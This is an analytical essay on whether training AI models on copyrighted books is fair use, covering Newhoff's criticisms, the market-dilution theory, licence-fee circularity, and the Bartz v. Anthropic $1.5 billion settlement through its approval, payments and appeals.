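### Do machines "compete" with authors?

Newhoff returned to the subject after *Bartz* had settled, in The Illusion of More's *AI Works Do Not “Compete” with Works of Authorship*. He says the same error appears in Alsup's opinion, a report published by a group called AI Progress, and a brief that Blaszczyk and fellow law professors Brian Frye and Jess Miers filed in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. All three describe AI output as the sort of competing work that copyright is meant to encourage. The professors wrote that similar but non-infringing works are exactly the competition copyright should promote.

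Newhoff calls that statement "legally correct but factually misleading". Copyright encourages works of authorship, and a purely machine-made text is not one under the human authorship requirement. He would rather people called such text "material", or slop, and he wishes even Chhabria had avoided the word "competing".

The point is fair against anyone who counts raw machine output as a gain in authorship. It is weaker when a person has shaped the output, since Newhoff himself believes that someone who uses AI as a tool can be an author. Slater and Sinnreich read Alsup as having such people in mind. Whether the law calls a generated novel a work also matters less than Newhoff suggests. Dilution harms the romance writer only if readers buy generated novels instead of hers, and that is ordinary competition in either case.

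Newhoff had answered a similar competition argument before, when three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Matthew Sag and Christopher Sprigman, told the Federal Trade Commission that non-infringing output is lawful competition, much as in the markets for cars or groceries. He replied that authors do not compete as companies do, that no novelist wants every reader's undivided attention, and that artists thrive in a market full of other artists. This describes readers well, but it is in tension with the dilution argument. If reading one book can make people want another, a court cannot assume that a generated book takes a sale from a human one.

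### Whose market does the fourth factor protect?

The statute refers to the effect on "the potential market for or value of the copyrighted work". The word "effect" is broad enough to cover dilution, but "the copyrighted work" is singular, and Chhabria followed that wording by asking about the plaintiffs' own books. Sag (2026) develops this point in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, calling individual rights "a poor fit" for speculative collective harms. Chhabria had taken the distinction between direct and indirect substitution from an earlier article by Sag but rejected its conclusion that only infringing output counts. Sag now accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may count in appropriate circumstances.

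His objection weakens Newhoff's position more than Chhabria's, because copyright owners sue over their own works and nobody owns authorship in general. Newhoff nearly conceded this in *“Fair Use” is Not a Great Business Plan* on The Illusion of More, where he wrote that copyright law is "not quite designed" to meet the whole threat, because it promotes authorship by protecting works against specific kinds of infringement.

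Other critics reject the dilution theory even when it is applied to particular books. Authors Alliance, which favours broad fair use, argues in *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) that Chhabria's reasoning would condemn parodies and public libraries because they too can reduce sales. Neither example works, because Chhabria expressly excluded the harm that parody does, and a library that lends a book it has bought makes no copy that needs a fair-use defence.

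The group makes a stronger point when it says that dilution would be almost impossible to prove, because many things affect a book's sales and an author would have to isolate the effect of one company's model. The fourth factor makes this partly easier, since it also covers what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. But the author still has to estimate how the market would look if developers had not trained on copyrighted books, and booksellers have no figures for that.

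The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, calls the dilution theory a rewriting of copyright and warns that it would give publishers a veto over anything that might compete with their books, including control of genres and styles. This overstates the theory. The romance writer could object only to the company's copying of her book, and could not sue the people selling generated novels or a human rival who wrote in her genre. But if enough writers won that argument, copyright owners would gain a say over whether anyone may build a machine that writes new, lawful romances, which copyright has not previously given them.

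### What happened in earlier market floods

Slater, who spent fifteen years on Google's public policy team, and Sinnreich, a communications professor, doubt that large amounts of new work harm existing work at all. They begin with a fifteenth-century Venetian friar who complained that printers were flooding the market with cheap smut and driving out good writers. Printing later enlarged the audience for the classics. Publishers feared that paperbacks would ruin hardcover authors, but those authors earned extra money from paperback rights. Musicians' unions feared synthesizers, which musicians then used to make records more cheaply. Slater and Sinnreich also cite an estimate that more music now comes out in a day than in all of 1989, yet investors pay high prices for old song catalogues.

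They also argue that if generated works lack human creativity, human writing becomes scarcer and more valuable, whereas if people use AI to make something creative, copyright is serving its purpose.

The history is a good reason not to presume harm, and Chhabria did not presume it when he ruled. It is a weaker basis for predicting the effects of generative AI, because printers and paperback publishers sold books that people had written, and a synthesizer needs someone to play it. Rising prices for the Red Hot Chili Peppers' catalogue fit Chhabria's view that famous names will survive, but they are not evidence of how an unknown novelist will fare. The scarcity argument works only if buyers can tell human writing from generated writing and care which they get. Newhoff does not discuss these precedents in either of his posts on dilution, though he insists that generative AI has no technological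 precedent.

Authors Alliance offers chess as a hopeful comparison, since professional chess is thriving even though computers can beat every human player. But people follow chess to watch the players, much as they read memoirs for the person who wrote them, and few people buy a gardening guide for that reason.

### The Copyright Office and the courts since June 2025

Chhabria's theory had support from the Copyright Office before he ruled. The Office's draft report of May 2025 has a section on market dilution, and Newhoff describes it as guidance for reading the fourth factor broadly enough to cover harm to the market for the same kind of works. Slater and Sinnreich note that the Office acknowledged this was "uncharted territory".

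In September 2026 Law360's *IP Notebook* still called dilution an "unsettled copyright theory". Sag's brief, filed at the end of October, cited only *Bartz* and *Kadrey* as summary judgment rulings on training language models with books. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity and its allies had told the Third Circuit in *Ross* that dilution is a "recognized" harm, which is hard to reconcile with Chhabria's admission that no case had ever been decided on that basis. At an earlier hearing in the music publishers' suit, the judge seemed open to the defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*.

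The next important ruling may come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing the combined lawsuits of newspapers, publishers and authors against OpenAI and Microsoft. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 56 briefs from outside groups, at least 44 of which address dilution. In one brief, the Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, has no right to keep non-infringing AI-assisted romances off the market. Entertainment unions quote an early OpenAI employee who predicted that, as the company's models improved, writers of genre fiction would worry more about being replaced on Amazon. The prediction suggests that someone at the company foresaw substitution, but it would not show how generated books affect the sales of particular human-written books, which was Chhabria's question.

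## Pirated libraries, licence fees and the Anthropic settlement

Anthropic won on training but still agreed to pay $1.5 billion because Alsup judged its downloading of pirated books separately. Chhabria considered similar downloads by Meta and accepted them as part of the training.

### Does a good purpose excuse a pirated copy?

Each file Anthropic downloaded from Library Genesis replaced a book it could have bought, so in Alsup's view the author lost a sale, whatever the company did with the file later. He also doubted that any company could justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it trained on the file at once and then deleted it, though he didn't need to address that to rule on a permanent library. The Copyright Alliance, which disliked his analysis of training, welcomed this part of the ruling as a clear message about piracy.

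Chhabria rejected the argument that piracy settles the fair-use question. Fair use exists to decide whether unlicensed copying is lawful, so a court that starts by calling the copying unlawful has assumed the answer. He thought using a shadow library could still matter, because it might show bad faith, if bad faith counts at all, and might help the library's operators continue. The plaintiffs had no evidence that Meta's downloads had helped any operators. His ruling left open their separate claim that Meta had uploaded parts of their books to other people while downloading them through a file-sharing network.

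The Supreme Court has been inconsistent about whether bad faith weighs against fair use. In *Harper & Row v. Nation* (1985), it ruled against a magazine that had printed passages from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs, and it counted the use of a stolen manuscript against the magazine. In *Google v. Oracle*, it doubted whether bad faith has any role in fair use. That doubt doesn't undermine Alsup's reasoning, which depends on the lost sale rather than on Anthropic's state of mind.

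Alsup's approach is more convincing for books that are on sale. A pirated copy of a novel is a perfect substitute for a bought one, and Chhabria's approach would seem to let anyone with a transformative project skip the purchase, so that a film scholar could pirate every film she planned to write about. Atkinson puts the problem in his title, *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can’t You?* But the harm Alsup identified is small, at one lost sale per book, and is unrelated to the model's later effect on the author's market.

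Newhoff's objection is broader than either judge's. In his 7 July post on The Illusion of More, he asks whether "a technology built by mass copyright infringement" can make fair use of works when its purpose is destructive or irrelevant to copyright's purpose, and answers, "I don't think so." If "mass copyright infringement" refers to training, it assumes the answer to the fair-use question, a problem Chhabria pointed out. If it refers to the downloads, Alsup's ruling supports the description but not Newhoff's conclusion, because Alsup found training fair even though Anthropic had pirated many of the books.

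Newhoff's argument from the purpose of copyright also depends little on the piracy, and it would be the same if Anthropic had bought every book new.

### Lost licence fees and circular reasoning

Buying a copy of a book is different from buying permission to train on it. The authors in both cases counted the lost fees for that permission as market harm.

Chhabria called it circular to count unpaid licence fees as market harm. A fee is a loss only if the copyright owner was entitled to it, which is what the fair use analysis is meant to decide. A critic who quotes a novel could always have paid the novelist, so if unpaid fees counted, every fair use would harm the market and the fourth factor would always favour the owner. Alsup reached the same result more briefly, accepting that a market for training licences might develop but holding that copyright did not entitle the authors to it.

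Newhoff answers by citing a post by Keith Kupferschmid, the chief executive of the Copyright Alliance. Kupferschmid argues that circularity is a problem only when a court is guessing about a potential market, and that "a robust emerging market for licensing of AI training material already exists". On this view, a judge can count lost licence fees without assuming a market, because people are already paying for licences.

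The Second Circuit appeals court reasoned similarly in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a case about an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles for their files. The court counted the publishers' lost fees partly because a clearing house was already selling photocopying licences. But it also found that the photocopying was not transformative.

The same court reached the opposite result in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), which concerned a history of the Grateful Dead that reproduced concert posters at a small size. The owner of the posters had earned licence fees from others, but the court found the use transformative and held that the owner could not claim the lost fee as market harm.

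An existing licence market therefore shows that some users pay fees, but not that the copyright owner is entitled to them. If novelists began selling reviewers licences to quote their books, and some newspapers paid to avoid trouble, the other newspapers would still have the right to quote without one.

Newhoff comes close to this conclusion in discussing *Tresona Multimedia v. Burbank High School* (2020), the Ninth Circuit decision that Chhabria cited for the circularity rule. A school choir had performed an arrangement containing part of a pop song, and the court found fair use. Newhoff doubts that the case applies, because a school's use of small amounts of music is about as far from generative AI as possible. He then quotes the court's next statement, that an owner cannot keep others out of fair use markets merely "by developing or licensing a market" for transformative uses. He reads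 this as making the question of lost fees depend on whether the use is transformative.

That reading is right, but it undercuts Kupferschmid's argument, because the passage covers markets that owners have already developed. It also means that the licensing argument depends on whether the use was transformative. The lost fees are serious evidence of harm if Newhoff is right that the findings of transformative use were poorly reasoned, but they count for little if he is wrong. Bibas's 2025 ruling against Ross is consistent with this, since he counted harm to a potential market for AI training data after finding that Ross's use was not transformative.

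Kupferschmid told Newhoff by email that *Warhol* "calls into question" whether cases like *Tresona* are still good law. *Warhol* may cast doubt on their findings about purpose. But the Supreme Court considered only the first factor in *Warhol*, so it did not change the rule about licence fees, and *Tresona* binds judges in California.

Authors Alliance thinks a licensing market would mostly enrich big publishers, platforms and other intermediaries, whose growing power it considers a greater threat to authors than AI. That is a reason to worry about how publishing contracts divide the money, but it does not affect whether a company owes any.

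### National security and the authors' "subsidy"

Two days after his post on the rulings, Newhoff responded to another argument for letting AI companies train without paying. Rebecca Grant, a vice president of the Lexington Institute, a defence think tank, had written that American models must keep training on the best data to stay ahead of China. She included literature, particularly fiction, in that data.

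Newhoff argues in The Illusion of More's *Inapt Mixing of National Defense with Copyright Law Raises Broader Questions* that Grant's national defence argument has nothing to do with fair use. Courts decide fair use case by case, while Grant wants "a blanket exemption to mass copyright infringement". Newhoff adds that the government pays its defence contractors, who pay their own suppliers for materials and labour. Grant would have authors supply AI companies for nothing, even for all their commercial products, because the armed forces will use some of the results. Newhoff says a traditional conservative might notice that this "looks a lot like Communism".

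The comparison with contractors is a good one, and US law already reflects it. When the government uses a copyrighted work without permission, or authorizes a contractor to do so, the owner can sue the government for compensation, even if military need justifies the use.

But the word "subsidize", like the lost licence fee, assumes that AI companies owe authors payment for training. If training is fair use, authors no more subsidize Anthropic than a novelist subsidizes the newspaper that reviews her. Newhoff's reply defeats the claim that national security creates a duty to contribute, but it leaves open whether the companies owed anything. Lee, who disagrees with Alsup about the pirated books, also called AI a national priority in his Senate testimony. The US government has since sided with OpenAI on fair use in the New York litigation. Walled Culture's *US government argues that fair use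 applies to OpenAI’s training of LLMs* describes the government's position as of September 2026.

### How three plaintiffs became a class

Alsup's June ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated library, at first against only three authors. In July 2025 he let them sue on behalf of a class. Publishers Weekly (2025) quotes him as saying the class included "everyone who owns the specific copyright interest in play", which brought in publishers as well as authors.

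Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) put the class at nearly seven million works, but the final list had 482,460. A book qualified only if it came from Library Genesis or the Pirate Library Mirror and had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number. Its owner also had to have registered the copyright within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. Registration mattered because under US law only owners who register in time can collect statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. The class did not cover Books3, the first pirated collection Anthropic downloaded.

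Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to review the class certification and asked Alsup to pause the case. Alsup refused in August in his *Order Denying Motion to Stay* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), complaining that the company wanted to skip "the trial part altogether". The two sides had a preliminary agreement by 26 August, according to Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. The authors' lawyers announced the terms on 5 September in Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025).

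The range of statutory damages explains why both sides had reason to settle:

| Basis | Per work | For all 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| Usual statutory minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement, before fees | $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

The settlement pays about four times the usual minimum for statutory damages and about 2% of the maximum. A jury could have awarded far more, but the authors might have lost at trial, had their class certification overturned on appeal, or won a sum so large that a higher court would have cut it.

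### Alsup's objections and the final approval

Alsup did not initially approve the deal. At a hearing on 8 September 2025, he questioned how authors and publishers would divide the money and how people would learn they could claim. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Judge Blasts $1.5 Billion AI Copyright Settlement* reports that he gave the lawyers a week to produce a final list of works, which then numbered about 465,000. Tech Policy Press compares the payment to the $5 billion fine Facebook paid in 2019, which investors greeted with relief, and calls such sums a "speed bump" for AI companies.

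Alsup gave preliminary approval later that month but continued to criticize the process. The claims website had a button for claiming money but none for leaving the settlement, and he found that the lawyers had "steered" people away from opting out. He ordered them to take the site down until they had fixed it, as described in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup orders Bartz v. Anthropic class website IMMEDIATELY disabled*. In December, days before he took inactive status, he left his successor a memorandum about the lawyers' fees.

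That successor, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, heard seven objectors on 14 May 2026, most of them for two minutes each. She wanted to know more about the fees before deciding, according to The Next Web's *Federal judge holds back on Anthropic’s $1.5bn author settlement* (2026).

She approved the settlement on 20 July, for reasons set out in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). By April, owners had claimed 440,490 of the listed works, or 91.3%, and valid opt-outs covered only 1,802 works. She rejected complaints that the sum was too low, saying they ignored the risks of a trial. Some objectors wanted Anthropic to delete its models, credit its sources or stop training on scanned books, but she held that these demands went beyond the scope of the settlement.

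She did cut the lawyers' fees, to about $101.5 million. They had first asked for $300 million and then for $187.5 million, which was nearly seven times the value of their hours at normal rates. Writer Beware reports about $3,127 for each claimed work after fees and costs. This is slightly more than the $3,109 before fees because the money for unclaimed works goes to the owners who did claim.

Many authors will get half of that, because the default is an equal split with the publisher if the publishing contract is still in force. Educational works follow their contracts instead. Charles Graeber, one of the three original plaintiffs, expects around $3,100 for each of two books and has mixed feelings about the outcome, according to WNYC's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*.

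### What the class gave up

In return, class members gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, including the downloads and the training. They kept any claims over what Anthropic's models produce and over anything the company did on or after 25 August 2025. Owners of books not on the list gave up no claims. Anthropic must destroy its pirated copies of the listed books, and it did not get a licence for future training.

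If Claude reproduced a listed book at length, its author could therefore still sue over that output, but not over Anthropic's use of the book to train a model in 2023.

### Appeals, payments and new lawsuits

Two groups of lawyers appealed in August 2026 over their exclusion from the fees. One was Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak, two firms that had represented publishers. Cader (2026) pointed out in *Attorneys In Anthropic Settlement File Appeal Over Fee-Sharing* that their notice covered the whole judgment, but the firms said they would focus on fees. Under the settlement agreement, an appeal only about fees does not delay payments to the class. A class member filed a broader appeal on 31 August, objecting to the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books. Writer Beware noted that she had not filed it in the proper form and would have to refile.

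Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* that authors began receiving money in the week of 23 November, at $2,203.56 per work, or roughly 70% of each award. This first round covered only works whose owners agreed on how to divide the money. EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement* (2026) reports that Bloomsbury, which has 14,087 titles on the list, said on 7 December that it had received £7.2 million.

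Anthropic had until September 2027 to finish paying into the fund, but its stock market flotation brought the date forward. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reports that the final instalment fell due within 30 days. The whole settlement is less than 2% of the size of the flotation.

About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have filed their own suits. They include Laura Esquivel, the Mexican novelist, and her nephew Jordi Castells. Both missed the opt-out deadline, but Martínez-Olguín excused them. Esquivel had suffered a stroke and could not understand the notice, which she said came without a Spanish translation. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) also mentions separate suits by the journalist John Carreyrou and by Chicken Soup for the Soul, and says more may follow.

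### The settlement and Newhoff's argument

Newhoff does not appear to have commented publicly on the settlement, and he might not agree that it leaves most of his argument unaffected. The case ended before an appeals court could review Alsup's ruling on training, so Newhoff's objections to that ruling can now succeed only in another case. Anthropic has been quick to use the ruling, which its deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, calls a landmark showing "that training AI on books is fair use under copyright law" in Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026).

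The settlement also complicates the phrase "built by mass copyright infringement". News reports, including Fortune's, say that Anthropic trained Claude on the pirated books. In the settlement agreement, Anthropic states that it did not use any of the Library Genesis or Pirate Library Mirror collections to train its commercially released language models. This is Anthropic's own account, and it does not cover Books3. If it is accurate, the class received $1.5 billion mainly because Anthropic downloaded and kept the books, rather than because it used them to train the Claude models it released.

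For the same reason, $3,000 is a poor guide to what a training licence is worth. The figure reflects statutory damages and the risks of a trial. The settlement paid nothing for unregistered books, though a model can learn as much from them. It also does not require Anthropic to pay for permission in future. Under Alsup's ruling, a company can buy a used paperback, scan it and train on it, and the author earns nothing from the sale or the training.
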